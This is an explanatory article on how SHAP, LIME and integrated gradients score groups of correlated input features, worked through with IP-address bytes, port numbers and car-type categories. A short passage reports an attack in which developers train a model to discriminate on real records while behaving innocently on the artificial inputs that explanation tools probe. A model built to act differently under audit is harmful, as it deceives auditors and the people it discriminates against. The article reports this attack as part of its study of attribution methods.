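# Grouping correlated input features for SHAP and other attribution methods

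## Feature attribution and inputs that span several columns

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction for a single input by scoring how much each feature contributed to it. The best-known are SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. On tabular data, they usually score each column, but a column does not always correspond to something a person would name. A category such as the make of a car is usually encoded as several columns of zeros and ones, and a photograph becomes thousands of pixels. Anyone explaining such a model has to choose whether to score these inputs separately or group those that belong together, and the choice can change the scores considerably.

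Network traffic is a clear example. A packet classifier is a program that sorts packets by the kind of traffic they carry. Many work from the header, the short block of addressing information at the front of a packet. *Online Network Traffic Classification Based on External Attention and Convolution* (2023) describes one that reads the header byte by byte, each byte being a number from 0 to 255. A header also divides into fields, each with one meaning, and a field is often several bytes long. An address in the common IPv4 format, for example, takes up four. This classifier drops the addresses, on the ground that they depend on the local network and have little to do with the type of traffic. However, *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes the two addresses, the two port numbers and the transport protocol as the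 standard key for deciding which packets belong to the same flow.

Suppose a classifier keeps the IP addresses as input and labels a packet from 192.0.2.17 as video, and an attribution method gives the third byte, the 2, a score of 0.12. Some 16 million addresses have 2 as their third byte, and they have nothing else in common. The 2 identifies a network only together with the 192 and the 0 before it. The model may be responding to the whole address, with this byte receiving part of the credit, or the score may reflect the model's output on nonexistent addresses that the method created. To tell which, we need to look at how attribution methods compute their scores.

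### Shapley values and SHAP

Let *f* be the model and *x* an input with *M* features. A local attribution explains the prediction *f*(*x*), not the model's behaviour over a dataset. Most local attributions are additive, meaning that the feature scores sum to the difference between *f*(*x*) and some reference, such as the model's average output.

The usual way to measure one feature's contribution is to compare the model's output with and without it, alongside different sets of other features. A coalition *S* is the set of features that keep their actual values while the rest are replaced or averaged out. The value function *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. It equals *f*(*x*) when *S* contains every feature and the average or reference prediction when *S* is empty.

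The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. With features as players, the score of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when *j* joins the coalition *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of *S* arrive before *j*. So the formula averages a feature's contribution over all orders of arrival.

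*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example with the model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ and the input (1, 1). If a missing feature takes the value 0, then *v* is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of ½. If the reference input is (1, 0) instead, the scores become 0 and 1, even though the model and the prediction are the same. This is because feature 1 already has its actual value in the reference input, so adding it contributes nothing in either order.

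Shapley showed that his formula is the only one with four properties: the scores add up to the total; two features get the same score if they contribute equally to every coalition; a feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes *v*; and a feature's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each game.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already applied the idea to individual predictions in 2010, but it became popular through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Several earlier methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the form *g*(*z*) = *φ*₀ + Σ*φⱼzⱼ*, where each *zⱼ* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are the only coefficients for this form that satisfy a short list of conditions. They also introduced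 practical ways to estimate these values, because *M* features form 2^*M* coalitions, and evaluating them all is impractical beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP samples coalitions and recovers the scores from a weighted linear regression. TreeSHAP, which came later, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact scores quickly. The theorem takes the value function as given, but columns that belong together cause problems in choosing that function.

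### Known columns, missing columns and correlation

A model needs a number in every column, so *v*(*S*) requires some rule for filling in the missing ones. Two rules dominate:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here *x_S* stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing columns. The marginal value function draws the missing columns without regard to the known values. In practice, one copies them from another record in the data, runs the model on the combined record, and averages over many such records. The conditional value function draws the missing columns given the known values, as if one used only records that match *x* on the columns in *S*.

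For independent features the two coincide, because the known columns carry no information about the missing ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) prove in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that the Shapley value in a linear model with coefficients *βⱼ* then reduces to *βⱼ*(*xⱼ* − E[*Xⱼ*]), so each score depends only on its own column. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) uses the same linear setting to show how correlation makes one column's score depend on another column's value.

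For example, a model might use only its first column, *f*(*x*) = *x*₁, where the two columns are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *ρ*. Under the marginal function, the second column doesn't affect the output, so the scores are *x*₁ and 0. Under the conditional function, the expected output given *x*₂ alone is *ρx*₂, so the scores are *x*₁ − *ρx*₂/2 for the first column and *ρx*₂/2 for the second. If the second column is an exact copy of the first, each column gets *x*₁/2, although the model never uses the copy. The two scores add up to *x*₁ under both functions.

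Whether giving the second column that half is a mistake depends on the question. Someone debugging the model wants to know that the second column has no effect on its output, but someone asking which observations were informative about the prediction has reason to credit both columns. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over which function to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal function for almost all uses because, they argue, the conditional one confuses association with causal effect. Aas and colleagues object that the marginal function evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data.

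IP addresses illustrate the objection. If one packet comes from 192.0.2.17 and another from 198.51.100.7, the marginal rule may compute *v* for a coalition that lacks the third byte by copying that byte from the second packet into the first. This produces 192.0.100.17, an address that may never appear in the data. A mixture of values from different records that does not occur in real data is called an off-data input. The model still returns a number for such an input, but training never constrained that number. The product example has the same weakness. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal in the data, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, yet the even split depends on the model's output at those two points.

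Common software has this problem. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but proposed an estimation method that computes the marginal one. Recent releases of TreeSHAP also default to the marginal function, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, distinguish a version of the marginal function that copies all missing columns from one record from a version that draws each column separately. If the last two bytes of an address are missing, the first version at least fills them with a pair that occurs in some record.

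A dishonest developer can also use off-data inputs to hide how a model behaves. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on real records but not on the artificial mixtures that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. The resulting explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

The conditional function avoids the mixtures, but the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated for every coalition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with large networks already trained on tabular data. Aas and colleagues made the first serious attempt, using simulated data for which they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well at zero correlation but was less accurate than all of their alternatives once the correlation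 passed 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features and a tree-based model, the mean absolute error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP, 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 0.199 for the best of the new methods, which relied on similar training records when a coalition had at most three features and on a Gaussian approximation otherwise. These errors measure distance from the conditional values, so they don't establish whether those values are the right target, but they do show that the standard tools don't produce conditional scores when columns are correlated.

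### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single input *x*. It makes many perturbed copies of *x* by switching random subsets of features off, runs the complicated model *f* on each copy, and fits a linear function *g* of the on/off switches *z* by minimising Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*x_z*) − *g*(*z*))² plus a penalty for complexity. Here *x_z* is the perturbed copy, and the weight *π*(*z*) is larger for copies closer to *x*. The coefficients of *g* are the scores. KernelSHAP is the same regression with no penalty and with weights that produce Shapley values, which LIME's own weights do not. For a model that predicts the probability that a driver will crash, Aas and colleagues explain that Shapley values account for the gap between the prediction for this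 driver and the average over all drivers, while LIME's scores account for the gap between this driver and an average over similar ones. One LIME switch can cover several columns, such as all four bytes of an address, if the user sets it up that way before the fit.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, applies to models with a gradient, such as neural networks. It starts from a baseline input *x*′, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to *x*, summing each feature's gradient along the way:

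$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The method sums gradients along a path because the gradient at *x* alone can mislead. Sarpong and Commey give the function 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1, so the local gradient makes the feature look irrelevant. The integral recovers the full 0.993. But the path also passes through inputs that don't occur in real data. For example, the midpoint between 0.0.0.0 and 192.0.2.17 is 96.0.1.8½, which is not a valid address. Adding the scores over a group is simpler here than with Shapley values, because all the columns move along the path together and the group's share of the total is the sum of its members' shares.

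### Scoring a group

There are three ways to give a group of columns a Shapley-type score. The summed score computes *φⱼ* for every column and adds up the members. The group score treats the whole group as one player from the start, so its columns are always known together or missing together. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, write it by putting groups where the Shapley formula has features. If the columns fall into *K* groups, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of those groups, the score of group *G* is

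$$\phi_G=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal{G}\setminus\{G\}}\frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup G)-v(T)\bigr]$$

where *T* runs over sets of groups and |*T*| counts groups, not columns.

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, gives each column its own score while taking the groups into account. It averages a column's contribution over only those orders in which the columns of each group arrive consecutively. The Owen values of a group's columns add up to the group score, so the method in effect scores the groups first and then divides each group's score among its columns.

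Summed scores, group scores and Owen values can differ even for a simple product of three columns. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ at (1, 1, 1), with missing values set to 0 and the first two columns grouped. All the credit goes to whichever column is added last. When the three columns are added in random order, each is last a third of the time, so the pair's summed score is ⅔. When the pair is treated as a single player, it is last half the time, so its group score is ½. The Owen values are ¼, ¼ and ½. In this model, splitting a field into more columns raises its summed score but doesn't change its group score. The two scores can agree, for instance when the model is a sum of separate functions of each group and the groups are independent.

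The group score also takes far less computation. The number of terms in the sum falls from 2^(*M*−1) for *M* columns to 2^(*K*−1) for *K* groups. With 50 columns in 5 groups of ten, the number of coalitions falls from about 10¹⁵ to 32. The Owen value needs at most about 82,000 coalitions in this case, because it never splits more than one group at a time. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed score, which takes longer to compute and is not in general a Shapley value of the game between groups. Computing time is a weaker argument against the summed score for tree models, because TreeSHAP computes all the column scores quickly and adding them up takes almost no time.

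Grouping also makes the choice between marginal and conditional functions matter less. If the groups are independent of one another, both functions give the same group scores, even when the columns within a group depend strongly on each other, because the calculation never separates those columns. A method that always swaps a whole address will not produce a nonexistent address, but it may still pair a real address with a port or protocol that never goes with it.

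The groups must be chosen first, and there is more than one sensible way to choose them. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping either by meaning or by dependence. Grouping by meaning puts together columns with a common origin or definition, such as the four bytes of an address, or the size, age and number of rooms of a house. Grouping by dependence puts together columns that are correlated in the data. A third option is to group features whose joint effect in the model is more than the sum of their separate effects. These principles can produce different groups. Two independent features in *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ would be grouped by joint effect but not by correlation, and the reverse is true of two nearly identical features in *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The bytes of an address share a meaning, but whether they are correlated depends on the traffic, and whether the model combines them depends on its training.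 Groups can also be nested in a tree. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard and that trying several groupings on the same prediction can be informative. Sarpong and Commey want every study to state its grouping, because scores for pixels cannot otherwise be compared with scores for regions of an image.

Aas and colleagues grouped correlated features in a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features. The features summarised a year of daily account data, with the mean, maximum, minimum and two measures of spread for most of the series, so many of them overlapped. They sorted the features into twelve groups with a clustering algorithm based on rank correlation, then added up the scores within each group. For one customer, the twelfth group raised the predicted probability of default more than any other group according to their conditional estimates, but lowered it more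 than any other according to ordinary KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the true scores for real data, so the example does not prove the conditional estimates right. It does show that the two value functions can disagree even on the direction of a group's effect after the scores of its correlated members are summed.

### Fidelity and the deletion test

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. The correct scores for a real model aren't known, so researchers rely on indirect checks, most commonly the deletion test. They overwrite the highest-scored feature with a reference value, then the next highest, and so on, and record the model's output at every step. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should change quickly at first, and at least faster than if the features were removed in random order. The area under the resulting curve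 summarizes the result in one number. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use a variant that tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction, because removing important features should soon make the model uncertain.

An explanation can do well on such a test without being useful to the person reading it. In the same audit, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with scores from eight versions of the Shapley value. The standard metrics poorly predicted how clear the analysts found an explanation. The explanations made the analysts more confident, but none of the versions made their decisions more accurate.

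The deletion test can also create off-data inputs when it deletes one of several columns that belong together. For example, overwriting the third byte of 192.0.2.17 with zero gives 192.0.0.17, a different address that may not appear in the model's training data. If the prediction then changes, the byte may have mattered, or the model may be behaving erratically on an unfamiliar input. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that the second explanation can account for all of a method's apparent success. A method that scores columns highly because of the model's output on impossible combinations of values can therefore do well on a test that produces similar combinations.

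Deleting a whole field at once avoids broken addresses but makes grouped and single-column explanations harder to compare. The first deletion may remove four columns for a grouped explanation and only one for a single-column explanation, so the grouped explanation can show a steeper drop at that step just because more of the input is gone. A fair comparison has to remove the same number of columns for both, or compare each group with random groups of the same size.

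## A four-byte address and a two-byte port: a worked example

A one-line rule is easy to score by hand, unlike a trained traffic classifier. Suppose Rule 1 outputs 1 for packets from 192.0.2.17 that use port 443, and 0 for all other packets. The address is four bytes and the port number is two (443 is 1 × 256 + 187, so its bytes are 1 and 187). Rule 1 therefore outputs 1 only if all six bytes match.

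If a packet satisfies the rule and its missing bytes are filled in from a reference packet that differs from it in every byte, replacing any byte breaks the match. So *v*(*S*) is 1 if the coalition contains all six bytes and 0 otherwise. When the bytes are added one at a time, the last one changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each byte is last in a sixth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/6. The summed scores are 4/6 (0.667) for the address and 2/6 (0.333) for the port.

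When the two fields are the players, there are only two orders. Each field comes last in one of them, so each has a group score of 0.5. The rule depends equally on both fields, and the address's summed score is twice the port's only because the address has twice as many bytes.

The Owen values split each field's 0.5 among its bytes, giving 0.125 to each address byte and 0.25 to each port byte. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) describes this as a game inside a game, in which the players are the members of a group and the payoff for any subset of them is the Shapley value the group would have if only that subset were present. The drawback is that identical columns can get different scores. Here a port byte scores twice as much as an address byte, although all six bytes play the same part in *v*. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and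 colleagues, 2026) checks the Owen value against four classical properties and finds that it lacks only equal treatment of equal players.

### Longer addresses

An IPv6 address has 16 bytes. If Rule 1 checks an IPv6 address and the same port, 18 bytes have to match, and each has a Shapley value of 1/18. The summed scores become 0.889 for the address and 0.111 for the port, while the group scores stay at 0.5 each. Someone who compared the summed scores before and after a network switched to IPv6 might conclude that the port had lost two thirds of its importance, although the rule still requires it to match.

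The summed score is hard to defend on the grounds that an address imposes more conditions than a port, because the number of conditions depends on how the data are stored. For the same rule, the address gets 4/5 if the IPv4 address is stored as four bytes and the port as a single number, but 1/3 if the address is stored as a single number and the port as two bytes.

Grouping removes the effect of the file format, but the scores still depend on the number of groups, which the analyst chooses. Suppose the analyst puts the network part of the address (192.0.2) and the host part (17) in separate groups. There are now three players with 1/3 each, so the two parts of the address together get 2/3 again. Naudot and colleagues warn that a new partition defines a new game, so scores from different partitions are not directly comparable.

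### LIME and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out LIME's scores for a very similar rule. Their model outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is brighter than a threshold. LIME divides the image into patches and turns each patch on or off with probability ½. If all the perturbed copies have equal weight, the score of patch *j* is

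$$\beta_j=2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

where *z_j* is the patch's switch. If *p* switches must all be on, the average output is 1/2^*p*, and it doubles to 1/2^(*p*−1) once one of them is known to be on. The score is therefore 1/2^(*p*−1). When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit with 1,000 copies per run, the scores came close to this formula.

For Rule 1 with a switch for every byte, *p* is 6 and each byte gets 1/32. The sums are 0.125 for the address and 0.0625 for the port. With one switch per field, *p* is 2 and each field gets 0.5. The summed byte scores still have a ratio of two to one, but they are much smaller and account for only 0.1875 of a prediction that changed by 1. This happens because LIME with equal weights computes the Banzhaf value, a result that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) takes from Hammer and Holzman. The Banzhaf value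 is the equally weighted average of a feature's contribution over all coalitions of the other features, and these values do not have to add up to the total. A byte of Rule 1 changes the output in only one of the 32 coalitions of the other five.

LIME's default weights for images are higher for copies closer to the original. With those weights, each byte scores about 0.07 and each field almost 1, so the gap between summed and group scores is even wider.

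Long fields also make LIME's weights hard to estimate. Of 1,000 random copies, about 16 keep all six bytes of the IPv4 version. With 18 bytes, only one copy in 262,144 satisfies the rule, so a run of 1,000 will almost never include one. If each of the two fields is switched on or off as a unit, a quarter of the copies satisfy it.

Integrated gradients needs a smooth model, and Rule 1 is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the same is true of random forests, for which the method returns zero for every input. A smooth stand-in for Rule 1 is the product *f* = *u*₁*u*₂⋯*u*₆, where each *u* moves from 0 (no match) to 1 (match). On the straight path all six inputs equal *α*, so each has the score

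$$\mathrm{IG}_j=\int_0^1\alpha^5\,d\alpha=\tfrac16$$

The sums are again 0.667 and 0.333. To score the fields as groups, we give each field a single variable that moves all its bytes together. The model becomes *s_A*⁴*s_P*², with *s_A* for the address and *s_P* for the port. The slope with respect to *s_A* along the path is 4*α*³ · *α*² = 4*α*⁵, and its integral is 4/6, so grouping doesn't change the scores.

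This holds for any differentiable model. Let *s_k* be the dial of group *G_k*, and let $(x-x')_{G_k}$ be the vector *x* − *x*′ with zeros outside that group. The model as a function of the dials is

$$F(s_1,\dots,s_K)=f\Bigl(x'+\sum_{k}s_k\,(x-x')_{G_k}\Bigr)$$

and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_k}=\sum_{j\in G_k}(x_j-x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

If we set every dial to *α* and integrate from 0 to 1, the left side becomes the group's score and the right side becomes the sum of its members' scores. Both follow the same straight-line path. A Shapley group score instead switches the whole field from missing to known in one step, so the calculation doesn't use the number of bytes in the field.

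| Method | Address length | Summed: address | Summed: port | As groups: address | As groups: port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 4 bytes | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley | 16 bytes | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 4 bytes | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 16 bytes | 0.00012 | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 bytes | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
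| Integrated gradients | 16 bytes | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.111 |

Grouping therefore can't correct for field length in integrated gradients, but storing the data differently can. If the dataset held one column for the address match, *u* = *u*₁*u*₂*u*₃*u*₄, and one for the port match, *w* = *u*₅*u*₆, the model would be *uw* and each column would get 0.5. This changes the path, because *u* now rises linearly with *α* instead of as *α*⁴.

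In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) prove that a group's total under integrated gradients stays the same under any invertible linear re-encoding of its columns, with or without added constants, but can change when the re-encoding uses ratios. In their bankruptcy example, replacing retained earnings with its ratio to total assets lowers the group's total from 0.58 to 0.49 and its summed Shapley score from 0.66 to 0.50. The example sets the ratio to 0 for a reference company with no assets, where it is undefined. The Shapley group score, by contrast, stays the same under any invertible re-encoding within the group.

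### Why summed scores and group scores differ

Any value function can be written as a sum of interaction terms:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}d(T),\qquad d(T)=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T}d(R)$$

The term for the empty set is the reference prediction. The term for a single column is the change that column makes on its own, and the term for a pair is the change the two columns make together beyond their separate effects. Larger sets continue the pattern. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. Rule 1 has only one nonzero dividend, *d* = 1 for the full set of six bytes.

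The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members, a result of Harsanyi's that *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) restates. The reason is the same as for Rule 1. A term *d*(*T*) enters *v* only when the last member of *T* arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. So column *j* gets *d*(*T*)/|*T*| from every set *T* that contains it. Adding this up over the columns of a group *G* gives the summed score

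$$\sum_{j\in G}\phi_j=\sum_{T\neq\varnothing}\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\,d(T)$$

When whole groups arrive, *d*(*T*) enters with the last of the groups that contain a member of *T*. If *T* touches *g*(*T*) groups, each of them is last equally often, so the group score is

$$\phi_G=\sum_{T:\,T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{1}{g(T)}\,d(T)$$

Both formulas give *G* the whole term if all of *T* lies inside *G*. They also agree if *T* has the same number of members in every group it touches, so both split an interaction between two columns from different groups in half. The scores can differ only if an interaction among at least three columns is spread unevenly over the groups. Jullum and colleagues' theorem on when the two scores agree covers a case in which no interaction crosses groups.

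These interactions are in the value function and may not be in the model. The earlier model *f* = *x*₁ ignores a second column that has correlation *ρ* with the first. Under the conditional function, *v* is *x*₁ when the first column is known, with or without the second, and *ρx*₂ when only the second is known. The pair's term is therefore −*ρx*₂, although the model contains no interaction. Correlation between groups can make the two scores differ in the same way, even for an additive model.

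The interaction terms also show what happens when an analyst groups only one field. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives the sum for one merged group among single players, in which a group *G* receives 1/(|*T*| − |*T*∩*G*| + 1) of the interaction term for a set *T*. For Rule 1, if the address is merged and the port bytes are left separate, the address gets 1/(6 − 4 + 1), or 0.333. It gets 0.667 with no grouping and 0.5 with both fields grouped, so merging one long field and leaving the rest as bytes overcorrects.

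The even split between address and port also depends on the reference data. Suppose half the reference packets use port 443, the others differ in both port bytes, and none shares an address byte with the packet being explained. Knowing the address alone now raises the output to ½, so there are two terms of ½ each, one for the four address bytes and one for all six bytes. The address's group score is ½ + ¼ = 0.75, and its summed score is ½ + ⅓ = 0.833. The port gets less credit under both scores because a common port does less to distinguish the packet.

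Chen and colleagues have an example from credit scoring in which columns can substitute for one another. A bank can store late payments as two separate counts, those up to three months late and those more than three months late, or as a total and the number more than three months late. Their client has 40 late payments, all over three months, and a third column that is also high enough to push the predicted risk from near 0 to near 1 by itself. With separate counts, the first is zero and irrelevant, so the late payments and the third column get ½ each. With the total as a column, any of the three columns is enough alone. The terms are then +1 for each column, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three. The summed score of the late payments is

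$$1+1-1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac23=\tfrac23$$

while their group score has ½ in place of the final ⅔ and comes to ½, as it did before. The three-column term causes the whole difference. Integrated gradients gives the late payments about 0.8 under both encodings.

A summed score can fall when the risk rises. In another of their examples, two counts of late payments raise the risk, a third column lowers it, and all three columns equal 2. Increasing the first count to 4 lowers the summed Shapley score of the late payments from 1.33 to 1.16, and their total under integrated gradients from 2.00 to 1.50. The group score stays at 1.00. Two terms change. The term for the first count and the third column rises from −1 to 0, which adds ½ to both the summed Shapley score and the group score. The term for all three columns falls from 2 to 1, which subtracts ⅔ from the summed Shapley score but ½ from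 the group score.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a model trained on a public credit dataset and constrained so that a longer delay could never reduce the predicted risk. When they changed one of a client's payments from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late, the summed attributions of the late-payment columns fell under both Shapley values and integrated gradients, but the group score did not. A bank that has to tell applicants why it refused them would have trouble defending the summed attributions.

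### Two models with the same group score

Group scores also have a weakness. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of packets from only two hosts, 10.0.1.7 and 172.16.9.8, and the task, Rule 2, is to flag 10.0.1.7. Model A outputs 1 if the last byte is 7. Model B outputs 1 if the first byte is 10. Both classify every packet in the data correctly and have an average output of ½.

To explain a packet from 10.0.1.7, the marginal function copies the missing bytes from a randomly chosen packet. Under model A, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the last byte is known and ½ otherwise, because the last byte is 7 in half of the packets. The last byte therefore scores 0.5 and the other three score 0. Under model B, the first byte scores 0.5 and the rest score 0. These scores correctly identify the byte that each model uses.

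Under the conditional function, both models get the same scores. The two hosts differ in every byte, so any known byte identifies the host. For both models, *v* is ½ for the empty coalition and 1 for all others. The first byte added therefore contributes ½, and each of the four bytes comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each scores ½ × ¼ = 0.125. Three of them get credit although the model doesn't use them. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) call marginal scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data.

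The group score of the address is 0.5 for both models under both functions. The address is the only group, so its score is the prediction minus the average prediction.

The marginal function can tell the models apart only because it uses off-data inputs. Four bytes form 16 coalitions. When all four are known, the address is 10.0.1.7, and when none are, it is one of the two real addresses. The other 14 coalitions combine bytes from both hosts whenever the copied packet comes from 172.16.9.8, which is half the time. None of the resulting addresses occurs in the data:

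| Output | Addresses that never occur |
|---|---|
| Only model A outputs 1 | 172.16.9.7, 172.0.9.7, 172.16.1.7, 172.0.1.7 |
| Only model B outputs 1 | 10.16.9.8, 10.0.9.8, 10.16.1.8, 10.0.1.8 |
| Both output 1 | 10.16.9.7, 10.0.9.7, 10.16.1.7 |
| Both output 0 | 172.0.9.8, 172.16.1.8, 172.0.1.8 |

The models disagree on eight of the 14 but agree on both real addresses, so a method that avoids all 14 cannot distinguish the models.

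Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove the general result that two models with the same output on all realistic inputs always have the same conditional scores. With other ways of removing features, the possible gap between the models' value functions grows with the share of filled-in inputs that are unrealistic. In Rule 2 that share is half for each of the 14 coalitions, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 1. The actual gap is ½ for the eight coalitions on which the models disagree.

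Lin and colleagues regard equal scores for such models as perhaps reasonable. A good argument for this view is that conditional scores would correctly treat the deceptive models that Slack and colleagues built exactly like openly discriminatory ones. But ignoring off-data behaviour is safe only while the data stay the same. Suppose a new machine with the address 10.0.1.9 joins the first network. Model A outputs 0 and model B outputs 1. The marginal byte scores for 10.0.1.7 had already shown that one model relied on the last byte and the other on the first, but the group score had not. For the new packet, the group score is −0.5 under model A and +0.5 under model B, which only repeats the two predictions.

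Adding a port or other fields to the input would not help, because swapping whole addresses between records still produces only the two addresses on which the models agree. Grouping makes the marginal and conditional scores match here only because it no longer scores the individual bytes on which they differed.

Naudot and colleagues describe a similar loss in a fraud detector. They merged three signs of a suspicious login (a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN) into one player, which kept the group's contribution but hid each sign's contribution. They recommend merging features only when the group is a real unit that people would interpret or remove as a whole. An IP address clearly meets that condition, but merging its bytes still hides the difference between models A and B.

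Owen values with the marginal function would preserve the difference. With a single group, they equal the ordinary Shapley values, so the last byte gets 0.5 under model A and the first byte gets 0.5 under model B. They also distinguish a third model, C, which checks all four bytes and outputs 1 only for the intact address, so each byte scores 0.125. Under the conditional function, each byte scores 0.125 for all three models.

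However, marginal Owen values again require evaluating the model on off-data inputs. That does no harm with models A, B and C, because their rules are as clear for an address that never occurs as for a real one. But a trained network might respond to 172.16.9.7 in a way unrelated to how it handles any packet it will ever receive. The made-up address 10.0.1.8 is more informative. Like the new machine's address, it differs from the known host's only in the last byte, and both models give it the same output as 10.0.1.9.

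## Dummy-coded categories and car insurance: adding scores up or scoring the group

The analyst creates the columns for a category such as car type, whereas the bytes of an address exist before anyone builds a model. One-hot encoding gives each of the *K* types its own column, which holds 1 for cars of that type and 0 for others. Dummy encoding leaves out one type's column, because a car with zeros in the other *K* − 1 columns must belong to that type. Both encodings hold the same information, but dummy encoding gives an attribution method one fewer player.

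Suppose an insurer's model outputs 1 for a young driver in a sports car and 0 for everyone else. A third of the cars are sedans, a third SUVs and a third sports cars. Half the drivers are young, and age is independent of car type. The average output is 1/6, so the scores for a young driver in a sports car add up to 5/6.

If car type is a single feature, there are two players, car type and the driver's age. Learning the car type raises the expected output from 1/6 to 1/2 when age is missing, and from 1/3 to 1 when age is known. The Shapley value of car type is therefore ½(1/3 + 2/3) = 0.5, and age gets the remaining 0.333.

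With separate columns and the conditional value function, the columns for the other types also earn credit. Learning that the car is not a sedan, for example, raises the probability of a sports car from 1/3 to 1/2. The scores then depend on the encoding:

| Columns for car type | Car type (summed score) | Driver's age |
|---|---|---|
| One categorical column | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Sedan, SUV, sports car | 0.458 | 0.375 |
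| SUV, sports car | 0.486 | 0.347 |
| Sedan, SUV | 0.528 | 0.306 |

The predictions, the driver and the data are the same in every row. Even the choice of which type to leave out changes the result. Age always has one column, but its score also changes because the total is fixed.

### The category as one player

Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, proved that treating the columns as one player removes this dependence on the encoding. They take a model with one numerical feature *X* and one category *Z*. With two players, the Shapley value of the category is

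$$\phi_Z=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid Z=z]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(f(x,z)-\mathbb{E}[f\mid X=x]\bigr)$$

The proof replaces *Z* with its dummy columns in each term. Knowing all the columns is the same as knowing the category, so none of the four expectations changes. The group score of the columns therefore equals the category's Shapley value, and *X* keeps its original score. The summed score also uses coalitions that contain only some of the columns. The original game has no such coalitions, so the sum generally differs from the category's Shapley value.

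Their general formula merges one category's columns and leaves every other column as a separate player. To recover the original scores in a dataset with several encoded categories, the analyst has to merge each category's columns, for the same reason that merging only the address overcorrected in Rule 1.

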